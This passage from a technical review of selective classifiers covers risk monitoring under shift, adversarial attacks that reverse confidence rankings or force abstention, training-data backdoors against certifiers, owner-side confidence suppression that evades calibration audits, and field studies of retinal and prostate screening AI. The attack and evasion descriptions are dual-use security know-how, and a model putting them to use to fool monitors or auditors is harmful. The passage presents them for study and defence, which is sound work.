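An operator who can't anticipate the shift can instead watch for a rise in the error rate. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, do this with a running bet that the risk is above its limit α. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. After each labelled outcome, it multiplies its wealth by

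1 + λ(z − α)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen from past outcomes only. It raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ. As long as the risk stays within α, the bet has no expected profit, and the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ, however long the monitor runs.

With α = 10%, δ = 10% and λ = 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.8 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate rises to 30%, the wealth reaches 10 after about 15 outcomes on average. If it rises only to 15%, reaching 10 takes about 190 outcomes even with the best possible bet. Small shifts take much longer to detect. In Priye and colleagues' experiments, a monitor with 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change in the correct answers only 11.3% of the time.

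Timans and colleagues tested their monitor on CIFAR-10 images with a growing share of house-number images mixed in, and on satellite photographs from successive years. It reacted fastest among the monitors that kept false alarms within the promised rate. A simple running average of the errors often reacted sooner but raised too many false alarms. Every version of the monitor needs the correct label after each decision.

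*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that needs fewer labels. At each step it receives one labelled image and 15 unlabelled ones. A second network guesses the missing labels, and the monitor uses the labelled images to correct for the distortion those guesses cause in the estimated error rate. In a test on CIFAR-10 images with gradually increasing noise, the risk passed its limit at step 600. The monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, after about 2,560 more images had gone through the system, while one that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. The method tracks the average risk since deployment began, so a long period of low risk can delay the alarm.

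The same comparison included a monitor from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) that uses the model's own uncertainty instead of deployment labels. It raised no alarm during the test. Its guarantee depends on assumptions about how well the uncertainty reflects real errors, and a shift can break those assumptions too.

The system in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) requests labels for a random sample of recent inputs and uses them to compute an upper bound on its current error rate. It keeps answering only while that bound is below a set limit. Otherwise it abstains on everything, hands the work to people, and may return to an earlier model or retrain. The paper reports almost no unsafe operation, at moderate cost, on tissue slides from different hospitals and pictures in different styles. But with a 10% limit on the error rate and a 5% chance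 that the bound is wrong, the system needs at least 29 labels for each period under review, even if it makes no errors on those inputs.

All of these experiments monitored error rates over all inputs. To monitor selective risk, an operator would have to pay someone to label a random sample of the answered images.

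## Experiments that attack the abstention decision

An attacker can try to make a selective classifier accept wrong answers, which raises the selective risk. The attacker can also try to make it abstain on images that it would have classified correctly, which lowers coverage and sends work to whoever handles the rejected images. A certified threshold no longer bounds the selective risk once an attacker has altered the images. Its guarantee doesn't limit abstentions even on unaltered images, because it covers only the answers that the system gives.

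### Why low confidence does not mark adversarial images

Many attacks change an image only until the predicted label flips. At that point the two leading labels are nearly tied, so confidence is low and a rejector may catch the image. If the attacker keeps changing the image in the same direction, the wrong label's lead grows and confidence recovers. In the tests reported in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023), uncertainty rose until the label changed and then fell steadily. A rejector will therefore look better than it is if researchers test it only on attacks that stop at the first wrong label.

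One early defence used Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with randomly chosen units switched off, and treated disagreement among the runs as a sign of an attack. On CIFAR-10 it rejected 96% of adversarial images and only 1% of ordinary ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, then designed an attack that both changed the label and reduced the disagreement, and it got past the defence 98% of the time. Ledda and colleagues, who recount this exchange, add that the attack needed notably large changes to the images.

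Newer tests give a similar result for the ordinary softmax threshold. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, set thresholds that rejected about 5% of ordinary images, then attacked the classifier and its confidence score together. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 of its 255 steps. The softmax threshold accepted 99.4% of the successful adversarial images on CIFAR-10, 97.2% on images of house numbers and 99.9% on STL-10, a set of slightly larger photographs. Three other scores, based on logits or internal features, accepted between 97% and 100%.

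Adversarial images tended to get higher confidence than genuine ones in these tests. On CIFAR-10, the softmax score had an AUROC of 2.7%, which means the adversarial image had the higher confidence in about 97% of adversarial-genuine pairs. A stricter confidence threshold would therefore have removed mostly genuine images.

A small share of such images is enough to push selective risk above its target. Suppose again that a system answers 80% of ordinary images with a 1% error rate, and that 5% of the images it receives are adversarial. If it accepts 99% of the adversarial images, its selective risk is about 7%.

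### Reversing the confidence ranking

An attack can also do damage without changing any predicted labels, as Galil and El-Yaniv were the first to demonstrate clearly. Their attack lowers the network's confidence on images it classifies correctly and raises it on images it misclassifies. If a change would flip the predicted label, the attack tries a smaller one. Accuracy therefore stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy will not notice the attack.

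In the cats and dogs example, the network was wrong on the photographs with scores of 0.88, 0.66 and 0.52. Suppose an attacker adds 0.07 to these three scores and subtracts 0.07 from the other seven. Every score stays above 0.5, so no label changes and the network is still right on seven of the ten. But a mistake now has the highest score, 0.95. With a threshold of 0.90, the network used to answer on four photographs and make no errors, but now it answers on three and gets one wrong. AURC rises from 0.128 to 0.362.

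An ordinary adversarial attack must push an image across the decision boundary, and it fails if the change is too small. This attack only has to move images relative to one another on their own side of the boundary, so smaller changes are enough. It can also partly succeed, because the ranking gets worse as soon as one wrong answer moves above a correct one.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In one setting, the attacker could see only the target network's predicted labels and used ten substitute networks to compute the changes to the images. In the other, the attacker had full knowledge of the target network. The table gives AURC times 1,000 for changes of up to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.3 brightness steps. The last column shows the AURC of a random ranking, which equals the network's error rate.

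| Network | Accuracy, before and after | No attack | Attacker sees only labels | Attacker knows the network | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 436.9 | 555.4 | 240 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 185.1 | 553.3 | 223 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 209.8 | 521.6 | 229 |
| VGG16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 207.8 | 572.3 | 265 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 236.9 | 624.8 | 282 |

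For the ResNet-50, a perfect ranking would score 31, and the worst ranking, which puts every mistake ahead of every correct answer, would score 582. An attacker with full knowledge came close to the worst case. An attacker with only the labels still made the ResNet-50's ranking far worse than random, but the other four networks' rankings stayed somewhat better than random. This is probably because all ten substitute networks were ResNet-50s. Reversing a ranking completely therefore seems to require full knowledge or a good guess about the type of network.

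The damage is greatest among the predictions a user would trust most. When the attacker had complete knowledge of EfficientNetB0, almost all of the network's 20% most confident predictions were wrong. The network misclassifies about 22% of the images, enough to fill the top fifth of the confidence ranking.

A practical weakness of the attack is that the attacker must know whether the network is right about each image. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that a more accurate model could serve as a guide. An attacker might also not care which predictions are right. Someone who wants a lender to fail could raise the confidence of every decision to approve a loan.

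With a fixed threshold, the full attack would also lower coverage, because the network classifies most images correctly and the attack reduces confidence on those images. An operator who watched the abstention rate might notice the drop. An attacker could avoid it by altering only the images that the network gets wrong.

Some of the smallest changes may not be possible in practice. Changes of 0.0005 doubled the ResNet-50's AURC to 141.9 even when the attacker saw only labels. But 0.0005 is about an eighth of a brightness step, so saving the picture in an ordinary image file would round it away. Only an attacker who can alter the network's numerical input directly could use a change that small.

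### Ensembles and networks trained to abstain

Ensembles, which earlier gave better confidence rankings, also resist attack somewhat better. Galil and El-Yaniv's ensemble of five averaged ResNet-50s had an AURC of 63.8 (again times 1,000) before the attack. The AURC rose to 182.1 when the attacker saw only labels and used substitute networks of other types, and to 279.1 when the substitutes were also ResNet-50s. The single ResNet-50 had reached 436.9. But an attacker who knew all five networks raised the ensemble's AURC to 523.3, close to the single network's 555.4.

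Adding networks to the ensemble helped mainly against very small changes. When the attacker had full knowledge and made changes of at most 0.0005, AURC was 269.0 for one network, 176.9 for three and 133.7 for ten. With changes ten times as large, AURC reached 510.5 even for the ensemble of ten.

Training a network to abstain didn't protect it from attack. SelectiveNet has an extra output that decides whether to answer. A VGG16 version trained on CIFAR-10 answered 77.8% of images with a selective risk of 0.67%. An attack raised that risk to 8.29% at the same coverage. The network misclassifies 6.46% of all images, so its selective risk would be 6.46/77.8, or 8.30%, if it answered every image it gets wrong. The attack therefore moved practically all of its mistakes into the accepted group. For a ResNet-18 version, selective risk rose from 0.12% to 7.96%, just below the highest possible value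 of 7.98%.

Attacking the softmax values caused the larger of these increases. Attacking the output that decides whether to answer raised the VGG16 version's selective risk to 7.72%. Hiding the abstention rule inside the network is therefore unlikely to help much, since an attacker can do at least as much harm through the ordinary confidence score.

### Pushing all confidence up or down

Ledda and colleagues describe simpler attacks in which the attacker doesn't need to know which predictions are right. An overconfidence attack makes the network more certain about every image, so that the system accepts images it should have passed to a person. An underconfidence attack makes it less certain about every image, so that people stop relying on the system or have to check everything. Their 2023 experiments tested only overconfidence attacks.

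The most effective version of the attack increased the network's confidence in whichever label it already predicted. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, this reduced uncertainty without lowering accuracy. It did more harm on a mixture of 600 CIFAR-10 images and 900 images from CIFAR-100, whose classes the network had never seen. The system tended to reject the unfamiliar images first before the attack, but as the changes to those images grew, several methods began to reject the familiar ones first. This attack is easier than reversing the whole ranking, because people who submit unfamiliar images already know that every answer will be wrong.

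Ledda and colleagues also report that ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested and that dropout was the most robust. This result and the earlier finding in favour of ensembles could both be right, because Galil and El-Yaniv compared ensembles with a single network, while Ledda and colleagues compared them with dropout and a distance-based method. Part of the 2023 comparison also used the absolute level of uncertainty, but a rejector depends on the order of the scores. Under the largest changes, disagreement fell to about one millionth for ensembles and one ten-thousandth for dropout, and these levels don't show how much the order changed.

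### Whether adversarial training protects confidence

The standard defence against adversarial images is adversarial training, which teaches the network to label altered images correctly. Galil and El-Yaniv tried their attack on an EfficientNetB0 trained with one such method, AdvProp, and reported no significant gain in robustness, but their numbers are more mixed. Without an attack, AURC times 1,000 was 73.4 for this network and 69.1 for the ordinary one. An attack with full knowledge raised these figures to 144.7 and 291.5 with changes of up to 0.0005, and to 569.9 and 553.3 with changes of up to 0.005. Adversarial training therefore prevented about two thirds of the damage from the smaller changes but none of the damage from the larger ones.

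Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that adversarial training protects confidence as a side effect, because it makes networks cautious. For two classes, they prove that ordinary training leads a network to predict the true probability z of a label, whereas adversarial training leads it to predict

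z − β(2z − 1)

where β is how far an attacker can move the predicted probability. If z is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the network predicts 0.74 instead of 0.9. An attacker can then raise its confidence to 0.94, only slightly above the true probability, or lower it to 0.54 without changing the label. The proof assumes that training reaches a perfect balance between attacker and defender, which real training only approximates.

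They tested 23 adversarially trained networks, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. For each image, they measured the gap between the highest and lowest softmax entropy that an attacker could produce. On CIFAR-10, the average gap was between 0.34 and 0.92, excluding one network whose result they consider unreliable. The largest possible gap with ten classes is about 2.3. On ImageNet, the average gap was between 1.3 and 2.3, out of a possible 6.9.

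These figures don't show how much adversarial training helped, because the comparison includes no ordinarily trained network. A small gap also doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. The network with the next-smallest gap on CIFAR-10 had high entropy on nearly everything, and if all the scores lie close together, a small shift can reorder them.

Ledda and colleagues measured ranking more directly by mixing 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 images from ten unfamiliar CIFAR-100 classes and raising the networks' confidence on the unfamiliar images. Before the attack, six networks had AUROCs of 82% to 84%. Afterwards, five had AUROCs between 64% and 68%, and the sixth had fallen to 35%, which is worse than guessing. Most of these networks therefore keep some protection, but an attacker can still remove about half of their advantage over guessing.

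The two studies used different networks, measures and sizes of change, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. AdvProp uses adversarial images mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary ones, while the 23 networks come from a public ranking of models built to resist attack. Strong adversarial training probably limits how far an attacker can move the confidence score. Neither study measured selective risk at a fixed threshold on such networks, so how well a certified threshold would hold up is unknown.

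### Forcing abstention through the training data

Attacks of the second kind leave the system safe in a narrow sense, because they make it abstain instead of making mistakes. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) studies how an attacker can exploit this abstention. The systems in the paper abstain by a stricter rule than a confidence threshold. A program called a certifier tries to prove that no change to the image within a given limit could alter the predicted label. The system answers if the proof succeeds, and otherwise passes the image to a fallback, such as a person.

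The attacker tampers with the system before it goes into use so that a small mark on an image later makes the proof fail. In the experiments, the mark was a white square in one corner. On unmarked images, the network had almost the same accuracy and almost as many successful proofs as before, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem.

An attacker needs little access to make proofs fail. Lorenz and colleagues enlarged the training data by 1% with marked images that had random labels. In one test with handwritten digits, the share of marked images with a successful proof fell from 88.3% to 3.5%. For another network with the same settings, it fell to 15.6%. The paper's abstract gives a drop of up to 95 percentage points for 1% poisoned data, but the detailed results show that figure only for an attacker who controls the whole training process. For poisoned data alone, the largest drop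 was about 85 points.

The effect was smaller on more realistic tasks. On German traffic signs, the share fell from 83.0% to 40.8% for one network trained to make such proofs easier. For a larger network, it fell from 20% to 10% under one limit and from 50% to 32% under a looser requirement. Certifiers already perform poorly on large networks, so these systems would abstain on many images even without an attack.

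The main effect is more work for the fallback. If the share of successful proofs falls from 88.3% to 3.5%, the system sends the fallback 96.5% of the marked images instead of 11.7%, about eight times as many. A person also takes roughly a thousand times as long as a network to classify an image. The attacker doesn't always have to mark each item. Lorenz and colleagues give the example of an app store that scans for malicious software, where a mark hidden in a popular code library would appear in many apps at once and flood the human reviewers. They recommend designing the fallback to handle the full load.

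In a few settings, poisoned data meant to cause abstention instead led networks to give many wrong answers that the system would have accepted. For some networks trained to make proofs easy, the certifier still succeeded on 85% to 94% of marked images, but these networks had learned to give such images arbitrary labels. Their accuracy on marked images, averaged over the five limits tested, was only 8.8%. Proofs can succeed on wrong labels because the certifier checks only that a label is stable.

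Three existing defences did little against the attack. The first removes units that are inactive on clean images. Removing three quarters of the units in one layer raised the share of marked images on which the proofs succeeded from 15.6% to 38.0%. The other two look for marks that push images towards one particular label, and they found nothing because this attack doesn't do that.

An attacker can also force abstention by enlarging conformal sets. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) alter images to make these sets as large as possible, and they train networks to resist this attack.

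### When the model's owner is the attacker

The builder of a system may benefit from its abstentions. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants. Because openly refusing them could attract a regulator, the lender makes its model uncertain about them, which sends them into a long manual review that many will abandon.

The researchers show that a model's owner can lower its confidence on a chosen group without hurting accuracy. The owner retrains the model to spread its output almost evenly over the labels for that group, but with the correct label slightly ahead. In one test, a network sorted CIFAR-100 images into 20 broad classes, and the researchers suppressed its confidence on willow trees only. They aimed for about 19% confidence in the correct label and just over 4% in each of the others. Accuracy on willows was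 92.0% before and 92.2% after, and overall accuracy stayed at about 84%. They got similar results for white men in a network that estimates age from faces, and for people under 35 with low credit scores seeking home improvement loans.

A selective-risk guarantee can still hold while this happens, because it limits errors among the people who get an answer but doesn't restrict who those people are.

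The proposed audit groups predictions by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each group. This exposes underconfidence, such as a network being right on 92% of the images where it reports 19% confidence. On CIFAR-100, the average calibration error rose from 0.07 to 0.18, and the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.58 in the group with the targeted confidence level. On the loan data, the average error rose only from 0.009 to 0.029, partly because the targeted group made up just 2% of the data.

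The auditor must also be sure that the reported confidences come from the model in use. The audit therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the owner prove a calculation is correct without revealing the model. However, Rabanser and colleagues show mathematically that an owner can build a network whose outputs differ from the original's only within a chosen region. The calculation can therefore be correct even when the model has been manipulated, so the audit also needs the calibration check to reveal the manipulation.

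The audit can detect the manipulation only if its reference data include examples from the targeted group. Otherwise, the suppressed confidences never appear and the model passes. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the group from the reference data, the manipulation became much harder to detect. Willows make up 1% of CIFAR-100, so a random reference set of 1,000 images would contain about ten. An auditor who doesn't know which group to suspect would need a large and varied set, preferably one the model's owner did not supply.

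Large reference sets require a lot of time and communication for image models. Each reference point takes less than a second for the small models that handle loan and income records. For the network that predicts age, each image takes an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication. At that rate, an audit with 1,000 images would take almost four days.

A failed audit also doesn't prove bad intent. In the 2024 study by Ledda and colleagues, 21 of the 23 adversarially trained networks were underconfident on ordinary images, some severely. An honest owner who had trained a network to resist attacks could fail the audit because of this underconfidence. Rabanser and colleagues assume the owner has calibrated the model beforehand and treat a failure as a reason to investigate.

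### Training a classifier to reject altered images

Some researchers train classifiers to abstain on adversarial images instead of labelling them correctly. Many evaluations of these classifiers count every rejection of an altered image as a success, however slight the alteration. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) argue in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* that this hides a serious problem. If a car's system rejects a speed-limit sign because of a tiny change to the image, the driver has to take over unnecessarily, and an attacker can cause this at will.

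CCAT, an earlier method, largely exchanged vulnerability to misclassification for vulnerability to forced abstention. On handwritten digits, it rejected only 1.82% of unaltered images and was correct or abstained on 75.5% of images attacked with changes of up to 0.4. But for 99.3% of test images, a change no larger than 0.02 could make it abstain.

Chen and colleagues therefore assign each rejection a loss that depends on the size of the change. A wrong answer has a loss of 1. Rejecting an unaltered image also has a loss of 1, and the rejection loss never increases as the change gets larger. In the simplest version, the rejection loss is 1 for changes up to some fraction of the attacker's limit and 0 for larger changes. For each image, the attacker chooses the outcome with the highest loss, and the average of these losses is the total robust loss.

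Their system uses a boundary check like the one Tramèr used to turn a robust classifier into a detector. It rejects an image if it finds a tiny further change that would alter the predicted label. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 steps, every image starts at least 6 steps from the boundary, and the system rejects anything within 2 steps of it. An image altered by less than 4 steps is still more than 2 steps from the boundary, so the system answers correctly. A larger change can move the image into the rejected band, but even 8 steps can't move it past the band to the other side. The system therefore never gives a wrong answer, and it abstains only on images changed by at least 4 steps.

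Real images often lie much closer to the boundary. The table shows the total robust loss when it heavily penalizes rejecting inputs changed by up to 5% of the attacker's limit. The smaller limit is the one used in training, and the larger is 0.4 for digits and 16 steps for CIFAR-10.

| Method | Digits, smaller limit | Digits, larger limit | CIFAR-10, smaller limit | CIFAR-10, larger limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
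| Adversarial training with a confidence threshold | 8.5% | 100% | 50.1% | 89.5% |
| CCAT | 92.6% | 99.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial training with the boundary check | 3.9% | 9.7% | 43.3% | 82.9% |

The boundary check beats the confidence threshold in every column, most clearly on digits under changes larger than those used in training. It did worse than a confidence threshold on digits when rejecting large changes also carried a fairly high penalty, because it rejects many of them. On CIFAR-10 the improvement is modest, and an attacker within the smaller limit can still cause an error or a heavily penalized rejection on more than 40% of images.

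Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead leave the classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to check its answers. The verifier learns to recover the correct label from images altered to fool both networks. The system abstains when the verifier assigns the classifier's label too low a probability. Under attacks on both networks at once, with the same limit of 8 steps, the system accepted 57% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and on house numbers and 51% on STL-10. The softmax threshold had accepted at least 97%. Training on altered images produced nearly all of this gain. In one CIFAR-10 test without that training, the share accepted rose from 54% to almost 100%.

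The verifier also depends on the kind of alteration it was trained against. When the attack limited the straight-line distance between the original and altered images instead of the change to each colour value, the system accepted 96% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 95% on house numbers, but only 38% on STL-10. In the earlier example, where 5% of the images are adversarial, accepting 57% of them lowers the selective risk from about 7% to 4.6%, just within a 5% target. If the attacker switches to the other kind of alteration and the system accepts 96%, the risk rises back to 6.9%.

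## Field studies of screening systems that reject images

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness and often causes no symptoms until it is advanced. Screening programmes therefore photograph the retinas of people with diabetes, and some use software to read the photographs. Several of these programs can return "ungradable" instead of a diagnosis.

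A screening system that rejects images is a selective classifier in everyday use. Its rejector checks whether a photograph is clear enough to read, not whether the diagnosis is likely to be right, and it usually has no statistical guarantee. Field studies of these systems show how often they reject images and what happens to the patients, but not whether an abstention guarantee held.

### Clinics in Thailand

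Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses used to photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues watched nurses use the system in 11 clinics and interviewed them.

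The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the 2020 MIT Technology Review article *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject anything below a quality threshold. The nurses scanned dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Beede and colleagues describe a tension between the model's quality thresholds and the images that clinics with few resources can produce.

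Patients whose images failed the check had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for those who had no car or couldn't easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed a rejected image showed no disease, and sometimes wasted time retaking or editing rejected images. Slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse reported that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only ten in the first two hours.

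Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team then stopped referring every patient with an ungradable image and instead had an eye specialist look at the image and the patient's records first. This spared some patients a needless journey, but it gave the specialists more work and did not change the rejection rate.

A trial of Google's system at nine primary care sites in Thailand, from December 2018 to March 2020, covered 7,651 patients. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports a referral rate of 31.5%, which combines referrals for disease, ungradable images and poor eyesight. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. According to a review by Tran, Estevez and colleagues (2025), *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence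 for Diabetic Retinopathy*, the AI judged more images ungradable than these specialists did. The specialists agreed with the referral for 387 of 602 images, and a separate panel agreed for 236 of 409.

Google Research reports that the model has since provided over a million screenings. At that scale, each percentage point in the rejection rate affects about 10,000 screenings.

### Why rejection rates differ so much

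Tran and colleagues reviewed 18 studies from ten countries. They give a range of 3% to 24% for ungradable images, but some of the studies they discuss fall outside it. At a hospital in Taiwan, a trained technician took every photograph in a dark room, but only 69% were good enough to analyse. In German general practice, the AI rejected 36% of images and an ophthalmologist rejected 16%. The AI also increased referrals by 72%, though Tran and colleagues don't say how much of that came from rejected images.

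A counting rule may explain part of the German gap. That study used version 2.1.0 of the EyeArt program, as did a pilot study in Oslo, *Comparison of Validity and Reliability of Manual Consensus Grading vs. Automated AI* (2025). EyeArt couldn't analyse one eye alone, so a single ungradable eye made both count as ungradable. If 16% of eyes were ungradable and failures in the two eyes were independent, 1 − 0.84², or 29%, of patients would have at least one ungradable eye. The real effect is probably smaller, because whatever spoils one photograph often spoils the other. The Oslo team avoided the rule by uploading the same images for both eyes.

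Image quality also depends on the patient. Six of the reviewed studies mention cataracts or other cloudiness in the eye as a cause of poor images, and two mention small pupils. In one American clinic, 94% of images were gradable for patients under 70 and 85% for older patients, so the older group's images failed two and a half times as often. An overall rejection rate hides this difference, as an average error rate can hide a group with many errors.

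Better photographs reduce rejections without lowering the quality threshold. In another American study, most of the primary care staff taking the pictures had never photographed a retina before. They got usable images from 90% of patients at the first attempt, and from 97% after using eye drops to widen the pupils where necessary.

### Systems that reject too few images

In India, by contrast, a screening AI accepted nearly all the eyes that human graders found ungradable. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) tested the AI on 686 eyes at a community health centre in Punjab. The graders found 50 of the eyes ungradable, 21 of them with cataracts.

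| Human graders' verdict | AI accepted | AI rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gradable | 636 | 0 |
| Ungradable | 46 | 4 |

The study reports a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 8% for image quality, where a "positive" result is a gradable image rather than a diseased eye. The 100% sensitivity means that the AI accepted every eye that people could grade, and the 8% specificity means that it rejected only 4 of the 50 that they couldn't. None of those four had a cataract. The paper also reports agreement on image quality as a kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It gives a kappa of 0.69, but the counts in the table give only 0.14.

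The reported sensitivity for retinopathy seems to have the same problem. The abstract gives 99.6%, but the AI found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the human graders found it in 189, so the AI can't have found more than 66% of the affected eyes. The numbers fit if the study counted "no retinopathy" as the positive result, in which case the AI found about 65% of affected eyes.

A test on 500 eyes before deployment had shown a warning sign. Human graders found 16 of the eyes ungradable, but two of the three AI products, including the one the team later chose, rejected none. The third rejected 6.2%, about twice the human rate. The team chose the product that was best at detecting retinopathy, and comparing products on detection can easily overlook a quality check that never rejects anything.

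*Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy* (Kemp, Bascaran and colleagues, 2023) reports a test in Dominica of a system with no "ungradable" output. The system normally asks the user to retake a poor photograph, but the researchers left this feature unused so that the AI wouldn't influence the human grader. The grader couldn't read either eye in 52 of the 587 patients. The programme's rules required referral for all 52, but the AI classified 20 as not needing it. The retake prompt might have prevented some of these errors, but a new photograph doesn't help if a cataract is blocking the view. Kemp and colleagues note that patients with unreadable images need to see an ophthalmologist in any case, partly because the cause may itself be an eye disease.

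### What happens after a rejection

Rejecting an image protects the patient only if somebody else examines the eye, and many patients never get that examination. In the Indian study, the team referred 64 people for signs of disease and could reach only 28 by phone a month later. Nine had visited an ophthalmologist, and the most common reason for not going was the harvest. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (2026) cites a trial in Rwanda in which 51.5% of patients attended after an immediate AI-supported referral, compared with 39.6% after delayed grading by people.

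Suppose a system screens 1,000 people, rejects the images of 200 and refers all 200 for an examination. At the Rwandan attendance rate of 51.5%, 97 of them would never be examined, and at the Indian rate of 14%, 172 wouldn't be. Attendance could be even lower after a rejection, since these people have heard only that their photograph was unclear. A rejected patient who has retinopathy and never attends goes untreated, just like one whom the system wrongly clears, but selective risk counts only the wrongly cleared patient.

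Rejections also take up staff time. In the German study, staff needed between one and five attempts to photograph a patient's eyes. Poor lighting affects every patient at a clinic and can overload the people who handle rejected images, much as a deliberate attack can.

### What the accuracy figures leave out

Many studies leave the rejected images out of their accuracy figures. In Dominica, excluding the 52 patients with unreadable images raised the AI's sensitivity from 77.5% to 81.4%. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) evaluated a system in Liberia on gradable cases. Like selective risk, such figures cover only some of the images, but they don't reflect the AI's own rejections when people decide which images are gradable.

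Other studies count an ungradable image, like disease, as a reason for referral. *Artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy in low-income and middle-income countries* (Cleland, Rwiza and colleagues, 2023) lists several that do this, including the nine-site Thai trial. Under this rule, a system that rejected every image would have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero, so it would look perfect to anyone who checked only its sensitivity.

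Researchers can't calculate the error rate that the system avoided by rejecting images unless they know the correct diagnoses for those images. A second person can sometimes read a photograph that the AI rejected. Otherwise, the diagnosis has to come from an eye examination, which many patients miss. The Indian study also lacks correct diagnoses for the 46 wrongly accepted eyes, so it can't show how many of them got a wrong diagnosis.

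Even human judgments of image quality depend partly on convention. *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026) counts an image as ungradable whenever its two quality checkers disagree. A stricter human standard makes the same AI look more lenient, so whether an AI seems to reject too many or too few images may depend partly on the human standard used.

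The causes are hard to separate as well. At the Indian sites, uncontrolled lighting and power problems had made 26% of images ungradable. The rate fell to 4.4% after the team set up darkrooms, reinforced the equipment and made it easier for patients and staff to use, but the drop doesn't show which change mattered most. Few studies look at such questions. Of the 81 that Cleland and colleagues reviewed, 72 mainly measured how well an AI did a specific task, and only two focused on putting one into use.

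These field studies also set no target risk, so there is no promise that could be broken.

### Prostate biopsies from other scanners and laboratories

A study of prostate biopsies had a stated error rate and a cause that the researchers could control, although it used stored slides rather than a system in clinical use. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) built conformal sets from two labels, "benign" and "cancer". If a set contained both labels, the system flagged the slide for a pathologist. They calibrated the two classes separately and aimed for 99.9% containment in each.

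On 794 new biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners, the system flagged 22% and made one error, compared with 14 errors for the same AI without the conformal sets. The result is very good, but the calibration data can't support a 99.9% guarantee. The calibration set had 366 biopsies with cancer, and by the rank argument a new one has a 1 in 367 chance of scoring worse than all of them. The method therefore can't guarantee a miss rate for cancers below about 0.27% unless it puts both labels in every set, and a 99.9% guarantee requires 0.1%. The 837 calibration biopsies also came from only 123 men, so they weren't independent.

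To isolate the effect of the scanner, the researchers used 449 slides they had scanned on two machines and trained the AI on images from only one machine. In tests on images from that machine, the error rates were consistent with the guaranteed rates. On images of the same slides from the other machine, the prediction sets missed the true label more often than allowed at every error level. The tissue and the correct diagnoses hadn't changed, so the scanner must have caused the failure. The Camelyon17 hospital benchmark measured how well confidence ranked the errors but didn't test whether a guaranteed error rate held.

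The guarantee also failed on 330 slides from Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden and 1,220 from Stavanger University Hospital in Norway. In both tests, the laboratory and scanner were different. Different pathologists had also diagnosed the Stavanger slides, so some of the apparent errors there may be disagreements between pathologists.

Olsson and colleagues could detect these changes with a statistical test that compares the predictions for the calibration slides with those for the new ones. The test needed 49 slides for the new scanner, 10 for Karolinska and 12 for Stavanger. A hospital could run such a test before using the system on patients, though a small sample could miss a subtler change that still breaks the guarantee.

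The last test used 179 biopsies with rare kinds of tissue that were scarce or absent in the AI's training data. The system flagged 80% of them and made three errors, compared with 44 when it had to answer on every slide. Olsson and colleagues report an error rate of 2%, calculated over all 179 slides. But the system gave a definite answer on only 36, so its selective risk was 8.3%, compared with 0.16% on the ordinary biopsies. Of the 108 samples of benign tissue that can look like cancer, it flagged 106 and called the other two cancer.
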